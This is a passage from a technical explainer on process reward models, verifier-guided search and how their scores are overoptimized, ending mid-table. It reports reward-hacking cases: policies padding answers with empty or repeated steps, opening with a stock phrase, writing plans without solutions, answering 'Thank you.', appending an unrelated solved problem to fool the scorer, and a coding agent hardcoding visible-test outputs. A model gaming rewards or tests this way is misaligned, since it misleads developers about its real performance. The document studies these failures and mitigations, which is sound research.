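In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, removing the second reward lowered exact-match recall on ASQA from 43.4% to 42.0% and citation F1 from 85.2% to 81.6%. Removing reinforcement learning lowered them to 40.8% and 80.6%. Peng and colleagues used one model to score citations during training and another for the final tests, so these results are less likely to reflect one model's scoring quirks.

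In the main comparison, the same Mistral model reached an exact-match recall of 43.1% and a citation F1 of 84.9% on ASQA without tree search. Think&Cite with Llama 3.1 8B reached a recall of 45.2% and a citation F1 of about 81.4%. The two systems used different base models and retrieved passages differently, so the figures don't establish which method is better. They suggest that training a small model on both scores can make its citations about as good as searching with both scores does.

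## What happens when the search runs on these scores

The results so far are mixed. Beam search with process advantage verifiers beat best-of-N on MATH. In Think&Cite, citation recall rose up to 30 rounds of search but was lower at 40. A larger search budget produces more candidates, which makes it more likely that one is good, but also that the scorer overrates a bad one.

### How choosing the highest score selects for error

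A candidate can score highly because it is good or because the scorer overestimates it. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0. Let $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ be their standard deviations, and let $m_N$ be the average highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for N = 4 and 2.34 for N = 64. The candidate with the highest score then has these averages:

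$$\text{quality} = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}\; m_N, \qquad \text{error} = \frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}\; m_N$$

If both standard deviations are 1, half of the winning score is error. The table also includes two cases where one candidate in a hundred gets an extra error, drawn uniformly from 10 to 1,000. In the first case these candidates are otherwise ordinary, and in the second they are bad, with a quality of −3.

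| N | Winning score, normal errors | Quality, normal errors | Quality, rare large errors | Quality, rare large errors on bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.06 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 0.87 | −0.55 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.00 | −3.00 |

With normally distributed errors, the gap between the winner's score and its quality widens as N grows, but the quality still rises. Larger errors only slow the rise. Tripling them lowers the winner's quality at N = 1,000 from 2.29 to about 1.0.

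Rare large errors in the scores reverse the trend, because a big enough pool nearly always contains an answer with such an error, and the search selects it. If these errors are unrelated to quality, the search returns an average answer, so the extra samples don't improve the result. If they occur on bad answers, the search does worse than a single sample.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this contrast for answers whose score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a light enough tail, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution, and quality has a much lighter tail, then average quality falls back to that of an unselected answer.

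The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined mostly looked light-tailed. But they say that the independence assumption probably fails in practice, and a light tail offers little protection if the scorer systematically prefers one kind of bad answer. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) adds that best-of-N avoids the most extreme failures possible in reinforcement learning. For a broad class of reward distributions, including some heavy-tailed ones, the winning reward grows no faster than a power of log N. This limits how much the score can rise, but doesn't guarantee that quality rises with it.

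### How the best budget depends on the scorer

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive a limit on how far best-of-N can fall short of a good comparison policy. If quality runs from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is:

$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

C is larger when the policy rarely produces the good answers that the comparison policy would produce. ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error on the policy's ordinary answers. The first term shrinks as more samples make a good answer more likely, and the second grows as the search reaches unusual answers that are scored incorrectly.

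With C = 5 and ε = 0.02, the sum is 0.68 at N = 8, 0.24 at N = 63 and 0.64 at N = 1,000. Halving the scorer's error raises the best N only from about 63 to 100. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-N loses about as much as the second term allows. A low average error alone therefore doesn't justify a large budget, because mistakes on very rare answers hardly affect the average.

The decline can be large. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered GSM8K problems, and a general-purpose reward model chose among its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

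### Pruning at every step

Beam search relies on the scorer at every step and can't recover a path it has discarded. If the search has a 95% chance at each step of keeping at least one path that can still reach the correct answer, it has only about a 60% chance of still having one after ten steps.

The risk is greater on hard questions, where few candidate nodes are valid. Suppose the scorer's noise is normally distributed and a valid node scores one standard deviation higher on average than an invalid one. A search that keeps only the highest-scoring node will choose the valid one 39% of the time if there are seven invalid nodes, but only 11% of the time if there are 63.

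Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse this kind of failure mathematically in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*. They model a score as the true value plus a bounded bias and normally distributed noise, and assume that both are largest in the early steps, when the answer is furthest away. They still conclude that invalid paths become more likely to get misleadingly high scores as the reasoning gets deeper. A wider beam reduces this risk, because the search loses its last valid path only if enough invalid paths score higher to fill the whole beam.

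### Beam search against repeated sampling

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, February 2025) compares beam search with repeated sampling, which generates complete solutions independently and discards none. It tests two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, on GSM8K and MATH, and measures coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished path is correct.

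One scorer estimated value. The other was a process reward model that they describe as judging step correctness. Beam search won with one finished path and lost with 32. The table shows its coverage minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on the five difficulty levels of MATH:

| Scorer | Finished paths | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
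| Value | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Value | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| Step correctness | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| Step correctness | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

Across MATH, repeated sampling overtook the value-guided search at only four paths. The value-guided search's deficit grew steadily with difficulty, although hard problems are where a guided search should be most useful. The deficit also grew on unfamiliar problems, rising from 23.9 to 32.8 points on level 5 when the team left that level out of the training data.

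Repeated sampling outperformed the beam search despite using less computation. Both methods produced the same number of finished paths, but the beam search generated eight candidate steps for every path it kept.

The results are weaker evidence about which kind of scorer is better. The value scorer learned from up to 100 solutions per problem, sampled from the model it would guide. The step-correctness scorer learned from the public Math-Shepherd data, which Yu and colleagues found to be noisy, with some labels missing. Those labels come from counting successful completions, so this scorer did not purely measure step correctness. The policies also had different training data.

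To find out why searches failed, the team examined value-guided beam search with eight paths and 64 candidates per step. They completed each candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and counted it as valid if any completion was correct. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the model and the problems, the search discarded every valid path at some step, usually when valid paths were a small fraction of the candidates. In the rest, at some step the policy produced no valid path.

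Final accuracy can be lower than coverage, because something still has to pick a correct solution out of the 32. In formal mathematics or programming, a proof checker or a set of tests may be able to do that. Elsewhere, repeated sampling needs a scorer to make the final choice, and the scorer may pick a wrong answer.

### Tree search against best-of-8

In October 2025, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, measured final accuracy instead. They tested one policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, with its associated process reward model on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

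| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At least one of eight answers correct | 79.8 |
| Best-of-8 by final score | 72.7 |
| Best-of-8 by lowest step score | 72.2 |
| Best-of-8 by summed scores | 67.6 |
| Majority vote among eight answers | 71.4 |
| Beam search by latest score | 71.8 |
| Beam search by cumulative score | 71.9 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2 |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0 |

The differences between best-of-8 by final score and the two beam searches were not statistically significant. The beam searches used considerably more tokens, so on this evidence they were the worse choice. At least one of the policy's eight answers was correct for 79.8% of the problems, so choosing among the eight lost about seven points of accuracy.

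The "cumulative score" in the beam search is the sum of the reward model's outputs along the path, not a difference between two values, so the nearly equal results of the two beam searches don't show whether progress is a better guide than value.

Summing the step scores hurt best-of-8 but not beam search, probably because summing rewards length, and the unfinished paths in a beam all have the same number of steps. Greedy best-first search, by contrast, always extends the highest-scoring node anywhere in the tree, so it compares short paths with long ones, and it reached fewer finished answers than the other searches.

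Cinquin and colleagues blame the unreliable early scores. The correlation between a node's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of the solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Even a perfect estimate of value would correlate less with the outcome at an early node, because much of the solution is still undecided, so the lower correlation alone doesn't prove that the scorer is bad. Either way, a search that must discard paths early has less information about which path will succeed.

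Monte Carlo tree search avoided this weakness by using only the scores of finished answers, and it had the best average rank among the tree searches. The team tested only one policy and one scorer, and the scores were less reliable on problems unlike those the scorer was trained on. By contrast, Setlur and colleagues trained their verifiers on completions of the same kind of problems they later searched, which may explain part of the difference in results.

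*GPRM* (2026) addresses the weak early scores by showing the scorer a full answer built from each candidate step. At each step, the policy continues eight candidates to the end of the answer, the scorer judges the current step in each, and the search keeps a step judged correct. For a ten-step answer, the policy would have to write eight continuations at each step, or about 440 steps in total, compared with 80 for best-of-8.

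### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards and tree search

In *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), the report on its reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek described its failed attempts to use process reward models in training and gave three reasons for giving them up. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, automatic labels for their correctness may be poor, and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale. Third, a trained scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the process.

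DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search guided by a value model, then trained both the policy and the value model on the answers the search found. Because there were so many possible continuations, the team limited how many each node could have, which could keep the search from finding better paths. An accurate value model was also hard to train, so repeating the search and training did not keep improving the policy.

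The company instead trained with rewards based on checks a program could run, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem was correct. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Process rewards were therefore not necessary for a large improvement, but they might still have helped, since the report gives no measurements from the failed attempts. For search without further training, the report describes process reward models as useful for choosing among answers, and tree search as useful with a value model trained in advance.

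### Coding agents and hidden tests

Programs that check the output have no random error, but they can still measure the wrong thing. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) tested this on 30 programming tasks, from a data-format parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. In a database task, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test required both in one query. The gap between the two sets of tests is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate.

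Each node in these searches was a complete program, which the search improved over many steps. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the typical gap never closed with more steps, and in the worst tenth of runs the gap often grew. Its size depended on the combination of agent and search method, and none of the three search methods was reliably better than the others.

One search, using a method called AIDE, discarded a better program because it had a lower score. The task was to write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run. An early node contained a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search instead chose a later node containing a table of stored outputs for the visible test programs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

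Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent had written features that worked separately but not together, so the gap also includes ordinary failures to solve a hard problem. Adding combined tests to the visible set reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points on a database task but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

### Hedged selection

If the highest score is suspect, a search can rely on it less. Soft best-of-N draws one of the N answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be drawn. With $r_i$ as the score of answer i, the probability of choosing it is:

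$$\Pr(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

Here λ sets how strongly the choice depends on the score. If three answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their probabilities of being chosen are 57%, 35% and 8% at λ = 5. At λ = 50, the first answer's probability rises to 99%. At λ = 0, the scores have no effect, so the choice is no better than taking a single sample.

Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, a method for choosing λ. It needs a one-time sample of answers with both their scores and their true quality, and looks for the λ beyond which average quality stops rising. In a synthetic test, the score was accurate except for the top 5% of answers, where higher scores meant lower quality. With about 50 or more samples, the tuned method achieved about 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-N. If the score is misleading throughout, the best setting is λ = 0.

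The benefit is less certain when one setting has to serve several goals. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* tested soft best-of-N with 75 candidate robot actions. No setting was best for both completing the task and avoiding safety violations under every type of scorer error.

Huang and colleagues limit the score's influence in another way. Their method samples each answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and a fixed setting caps how much more likely any answer can become than under the original policy. With ordinary best-of-N, that cap is N, so it rises with the budget. Setting the cap independently of N gives a performance guarantee that does not weaken as N grows. Developers still have to tune the cap, because the best value depends on the scorer's error and on how often the policy writes good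 answers.

A third option is to subtract a penalty from the scores of unusual answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's prediction error on a new answer measures how unfamiliar that answer is. The penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%, but it could also make the search discard an excellent but unusual answer.

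These methods choose among finished answers, but the same idea can make pruning less severe. Instead of always keeping the eight highest-scoring paths, Yu and colleagues drew paths at random, weighted by score. This raised the rate at which the search kept at least one valid path by 1.6 to 2.0 percentage points on GSM8K and 2.8 to 6.1 on MATH. On difficulty levels missing from the training data, the improvement was 5.3 to 11.8 points. They measured these gains at individual pruning steps, so the share of problems solved didn't necessarily rise as much.

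Joo and Klabjan keep a set of nodes that score high and differ from one another, since similar paths are likely to share the same scoring error. They report an average improvement of 17% to 35% over ordinary search with a process reward model, and the best result in 14 of 16 settings. Their method and *GPRM* both use absolute scores rather than step gains, so neither set of results shows whether a progress reward would degrade less as the search budget grows.

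### Plotting the score against the budget

Developers can check whether a larger search budget is worthwhile by plotting the average score of the selected answers and an independent measure of their quality at each budget, using the same set of questions. The independent measure could be reference answers, hidden tests or human grades, but not the scorer that guides the search. For answers with citations, it should also not rely on the entailment model that the scorer uses.

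For best-of-N, one large pool per question is enough for the whole plot. Rank the M answers in the pool from the lowest score to the highest. The answer with rank i has this chance of winning a random subset of n answers:

$$w_i = \binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{M}{n}$$

Adding up $w_i$ for the correct answers gives the expected accuracy at budget n. Suppose that in a pool of four answers, the highest- and lowest-scoring are wrong and the middle two are correct. The expected accuracy is 50% for n = 1 and n = 2, 25% for n = 3 and 0 for n = 4, while the average winning score rises with n. Beam search needs a separate run at each budget, because the budget changes which paths the policy continues.

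It also helps to plot coverage. If coverage rises but the quality of the selected answers doesn't, the policy is generating correct answers that the scorer doesn't select. If coverage falls behind that of repeated sampling, the search is pruning valid paths. Easy and hard questions should be plotted separately, because in experiments by Yu and colleagues, search fell much further behind repeated sampling at the hardest level of MATH than at the easiest.

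Small dips in accuracy may be due to chance. With 500 questions and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about two percentage points, although comparing budgets on the same questions usually reduces the uncertainty. If the score keeps rising while quality levels off, the extra computation is wasted, so the smaller budget is better. If quality falls, the developer can stop at the budget where it peaked, or try a hedged selection rule and plot the curves again. Changing the policy, scorer or mix of questions can move the peak, so the developer should plot new curves after any of these changes.

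## How per-step rewards are gamed

Most of the failures in this section come from reinforcement learning, which can make a useless step common once it earns a good score.

### Repetition

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether step scores add anything to an outcome reward. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, and the total reward for an answer with K steps was:

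$$R = 5C + \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k$$

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $r_k$ is the process reward model's score for step k, between 0 and 1. A correct answer therefore added little more to the reward than five extra high-scoring steps.

The untrained model solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems. Training on the outcome reward alone raised this to 30.6%, but with the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. The answers also grew longer and had more and more steps. One answer, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, opens with "Understand pattern" (0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97) but does neither. Later steps consist of a single word, such as "ready" (0.12) or "nothing" (0.13), or of an emoji (0.20). Even these low scores are positive, so every extra step raised the total reward, which reached 146.42. That takes at least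 142 steps, even if part of the reward came from a correct final answer.

The scorer's training labels help explain the high scores for empty steps. Gao and colleagues used hard labels, as *Math-Shepherd* did, which mark a step correct if at least one completion from it succeeds. An empty step rarely prevents every completion from succeeding. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) adds that correct steps can outnumber incorrect ones even in wrong solutions, because many sound steps often come before the first decisive error. Models trained on such data tend to score plausible steps too highly.

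Gao and colleagues confirmed the problem without further training. They took a correct solution and padded it in three ways: with nonsense steps such as "Step done.", with copies of a middle step, and with copies of the last sentence. When the step scores were summed, solutions with the first two kinds of padding scored far higher than the original. Two common safeguards also failed. With a fixed penalty per step, all three kinds of padding could still beat the original, and dividing the scores by the number of steps failed when the last sentence was repeated often enough.

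Repetition also appears outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that writes critiques of answers and is rewarded when they resemble human critiques. Late in training it wrote the same critique repeatedly, so its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The developers then instructed the judge to check for repeated arguments first.

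### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

$$r_k^{\text{Clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

A step can then lose reward but never earn any. Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one, and leaves the last step to the outcome reward:

$$r_k^{\text{Delta}} = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

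Suppose a three-step solution has scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, an empty step scores 0.12, and η is 0.85. The table shows the total process reward for this invented solution before and after padding:

| Rule | Original | Second step repeated ten times | Last step repeated ten times | Ten empty steps added after the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.60 | 10.60 | 11.60 | 3.80 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
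| Clip | −0.05 | −0.55 | −0.05 | −7.35 |
| Delta | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With averaging, repeating the last step still raises the reward, because that step scores above the average. Under Clip, repeating a step never raises the reward, but it doesn't lower it either if the step scores above the threshold.

Delta's per-step rewards sum to the first step's score, so padding after that step can't change the total. The policy still learns to avoid empty steps, because reinforcement learning credits step k with the rewards from that step onward, which sum to $r_k$ plus the outcome reward. Later steps' scores therefore add nothing to step k's credit.

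This also turns a per-step reward into a kind of progress reward, because the training algorithm subtracts the average return it expects from the node before the step. If the scores estimate value, the remaining process reward is roughly the step gain. The Delta rewards don't add up to cumulative progress, however. Delta subtracts each later score from the one before it, so the total is the first score.

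The table gives accuracy on MATH in per cent, for answers written without random sampling and with it:

| Training reward | Without sampling | With sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Outcome only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Outcome + step scores, after 1 pass | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Outcome + normalized step scores, after 2 passes | 29.7 | 27.1 |
| Outcome + normalized step scores, after 5 passes | 12.4 | 12.8 |
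| Outcome + Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Outcome + Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
| Outcome + Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

Normalizing the step scores only delayed the collapse, so it would have looked safe in a short trial run. Clip and Delta each prevented the collapse, and together they beat the outcome reward by 0.9 points without sampling. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the combination improved sampled accuracy on MATH by 0.4 to 1.8 points over the outcome reward alone.

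### Value paid as a bonus at every step

Setlur and colleagues ran into a different problem when they rewarded each step with the prover's value instead of its step gain. The policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", and similar behaviour appeared in several training runs. After that phrase, the policy usually attempted the problem in one long run-on passage. One of the four published examples ends with the correct answer, 5n + 10 for the sum of five consecutive integers, but two others contain arithmetic errors.

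Suppose the prover solves a question 90% of the time. Rephrasing the question leaves that chance at 0.90, while a first step with a mistake in it lowers the chance to 0.70 and a very good one raises it to 0.95. The table compares the bonus for each step, before multiplying by the weight α:

| First step | Bonus from value | Bonus from step gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question | 0.90 | 0 |
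| Make a mistake | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Make good progress | 0.95 | +0.05 |

With value as the bonus, rephrasing is safe and pays almost as much as the best step. With the step gain, it pays nothing.

In theory, the two bonuses have the same effect, but only if the algorithm compares every step the policy could write at a node. Real training samples only a few of them. Setlur and colleagues say that subtracting the earlier value makes the updates less noisy. They report that without the subtraction, the policy got stuck on the trivial opening even though better answers would have earned more.

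If answers to unrelated questions all start the same way, that is a more direct sign of this failure than step counts, which might not reveal it because the policy adds only one line.

### Thinking without solving

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) traces another failure to adding up scores. The policy learned to describe how it would solve a problem without solving it. In one published answer, it uses seven steps to name trigonometric identities that might help and the last to suggest adding up the results, but it never calculates a number.

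Their explanation uses a real answer from training. Its first three steps introduce the approach, and the other six attempt the solution and get it wrong. The scorer, which they trained on the human labels collected by Lightman and colleagues, gives negative scores to bad steps. The sum column adds the scores from each step to the end, and the last two columns show the alternative that Cheng and colleagues propose:

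| Step | Score | Sum from here | Exact minimum | Soft minimum, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.01 |

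If we ignore the comparison with other answers, summing the rewards makes the three introductory steps more likely and all six solution steps less likely, even the fourth and sixth, which scored well. The easiest way to raise the reward is to write more introductions and stop before the solution.

Cheng and colleagues start from the way best-of-N often uses these scorers, which is to rate an answer by its worst step. Training should then maximize the expected minimum:

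$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_1, \dots, r_n)\big]$$

Let w be the worst step. The steps before it led the policy to write it, so they share its score. The steps after it can't change the minimum, so they get nothing:

$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Ordinary training code adds up rewards, so the team rescales each score in a way that makes the sum come out close to this rule:

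$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fraction gives the most weight to the lowest scores. As T approaches zero, the worst step gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0, so the rescaled scores from step t onward add up to exactly $G_t$. The experiments used T = 0.1.

The total can no longer grow with the number of steps, but like an outcome reward, the rule penalizes good steps that come before a bad one. In the example, the introduction gets the same −0.70 as the worst step.

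With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Training with the minimum rule remained stable for more than 200 steps. The best saved version reached 49.3% without using reference answers, compared with 48.3% for training on reference answers alone. Runs that used the process scores needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500.

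Combining the process scores with reference answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that improvement came from AMC23, a benchmark with only 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Without AMC23, the average rose only from 45.4% to 46.0%. The combination also gave the best average for the two other models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points, so it probably helps, though by less than the overall increase to 53.3%.

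### Hacking that the minimum did not prevent

Reward hacking still appeared at step 270 when Cheng and colleagues used the minimum rule without reference answers. The process reward rose while the number of correct answers dropped sharply. The policy had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing. Such replies contain no mathematical error, so even their lowest score is high. The scorer also bases each step's score on the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect that no solution will follow. Reward hacking occurred in every run that relied on process scores alone. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) report a similar collapse, to an empty opening sentence, with an error-finding scorer in *Reward Under Attack*.

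The reference answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this in the main experiment, but training could still collapse. When the team trained another model with the weight of the process rewards doubled, long, highly repetitive answers began to reach the right final result at step 361. The answer checker accepted them, and training had collapsed by step 365. The team then used a program to find repeated strings of text and tried giving those answers no reward, but the policy began repeating itself in different words, which the program didn't detect.

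### Too many steps and too few

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found that changing how a reward counts steps could push the policy in opposite directions. Their scorer is a language model that judges each step and then gives a verdict on the whole answer. One rule combined the share of correct steps with the verdict y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

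Here k of the n steps are correct. The policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps. At training step 80 it solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps, and at training step 270 it solved the same problem in 39. Both answers were correct, so checking accuracy on this problem would not have revealed the change.

Lengthening an answer with one bad step from 19 steps to 39 raises the share of correct steps from 18/19 to 38/39, which adds only 0.011 to the reward. That can still matter, because the training algorithm compares sixteen answers to each question and divides the differences in reward by their spread. If all sixteen get the same verdict, their rewards differ only by the share of correct steps, and the division magnifies even tiny differences.

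This rule had the lowest accuracy of the four compared. The most accurate rule averaged 44.0% on three benchmarks by ignoring correct steps in bad answers and incorrect steps in good ones. But without a penalty on the number of steps, it also led to ever longer solutions, and the scorer missed most of the errors in them.

A third rule gave each correct step a reward of 1/K, where K is the number of steps, and the policy put its whole solution into a single step. This increased its reward because the algorithm subtracts the average reward per step from each step's reward. If that average is 0.1, an answer with ten correct steps gets 10 × (0.1 − 0.1) = 0, while an answer with one correct step gets 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9, even though both total 1.0 before the subtraction. Combining the steps was also less risky because the scorer usually marked the first part of the combined step as correct.

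Cheng and colleagues found the same bias when they subtracted an average for every step. Their system used blank lines to separate steps, so the policy stopped writing blank lines and produced one very long step. They removed the bias by calculating the average per token and dividing by the maximum answer length, which is the same for every answer. Rahman and colleagues link step inflation and the collapse to one step to the lack of a penalty on step count. Such a penalty has to discourage padding without making one very long step the best choice.

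### Solved problems added to the answer

The third exploit in *ScalePRM* came from a rule that used only the final verdict, so it doesn't depend on how the reward adds up steps. The policy attempted the given problem, then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one case, the question was how many minutes a walk would take, and the correct answer was 204. The policy answered 2.5, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −1/2. The scorer judged the added problem instead of the original and gave the answer a perfect 1.0.

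Two versions of the scorer that judged individual steps gave perfect scores within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. A version that gave only a final verdict was not gamed until about training step 400. The remedy was to give no reward unless the response contained exactly one marked answer, one boxed result and no text after the answer. This stopped the policy from choosing which problem the scorer judged. With this check, a policy trained with the best scorer averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on reference answers.

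### Checks before and during training

The padding test by Gao and colleagues is a simple first check because it needs only a scorer and some correct solutions. A developer can repeat a step, insert an empty one, split a step in two or merge all the steps into one, and then calculate the total reward exactly as the training code will. If any change raises the reward, the policy may learn to make it. Scoring an empty answer and a polite but irrelevant one is also worthwhile.

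Scorers differ in how they respond to length, so length should be tested separately. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps by duplicating text or rewording it without changing the content, and the longer versions consistently scored higher. Their full correction for length raised best-of-16 accuracy on MATH500 from 44.8% to 49.2% with one policy, and the chosen answers were 44% shorter. Subtracting a simple length penalty shortened the answers by 11% but left accuracy unchanged. By contrast, Tiwari and colleagues found that extra wording changed the average score of two scorers by no more than 0.03. They scored whole solutions, while Zheng and colleagues scored single steps, which may explain part of the disagreement.

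Plotting the number of steps and the total length together during training helps detect gaming. If both rise while accuracy stays flat, the policy is probably padding. If the number of steps falls towards one while the length doesn't, the policy is probably no longer marking the boundaries between steps. Counting duplicated steps and identical opening lines can catch failures that these two curves miss. The counts are more reliable if they aren't part of the reward, since the policy can learn to evade any check that affects its score.

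It is most important to compare the score with true accuracy on problems that the policy doesn't train on. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that earned separate points for searching, for citations that looked well supported and for correct formatting. Its training score stood at about 0.50 while its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The developers first suspected the limit on answer length, but training collapsed again after they doubled it. Accuracy checks also have to be frequent, because a check every 50 steps could have missed the whole decline in the run that collapsed within five steps.

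Where true accuracy is hard to measure, rewording the answers and scoring them again is a partial test for gaming. A large drop in score is a warning, but the answers may still be wrong if the drop is small. Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy on a process reward model's scores alone, which raised its average score on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641. When another model reworded the answers without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, so about 43% of the increase came from style. The remaining 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems never rose above about 4%. The policy was a small model working on very hard competition problems, so it may have had little chance of improving under any reward.

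## How progress rewards are gamed

Step gains add up to the estimated value at the end of the path minus the estimated value at the root, so repetition that leaves the estimate unchanged earns nothing. The policy can't change the root's estimate, because the root holds only the question. It can raise the total only by ending at a node with a high estimate, which may be too high because the estimate is wrong.

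### Overrated end states

Suppose the root has an estimated value of 0.30. One path ends at a node from which the prover succeeds 60% of the time, matching its estimated value of 0.60. Another path ends in a fluent argument that rests on a false assumption. The prover almost never succeeds from there, but the estimated value is 0.90. The first path receives a progress reward of +0.30 and the second receives +0.60, so training reinforces the worse path more strongly.

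Errors at intermediate nodes cancel, because a policy loses the extra reward from entering an overrated node when it leaves. To gain from the error, it has to stop there.

A search selects such nodes because they score high, and training makes them more common. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* explains why this increase can be large. With the drift penalty described earlier, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each step by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If β = 0.1, overrating a step by 0.3 multiplies its odds against the alternatives by $e^3$, or about 20.

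Standard shaping theory requires the final potential to be zero, which would cancel the estimate at the end. The search could then distinguish between finished answers only by using an outcome reward.

### Three changes that stop the gains from cancelling

Small changes to the gains can make detours profitable again. Suppose a policy makes a mistake that lowers the value from 0.5 to 0.3 and then corrects it. The table shows what this cycle earns under three rules:

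| Rule | Mistake | Correction | One cycle | Ten cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gains | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0 | 0 |
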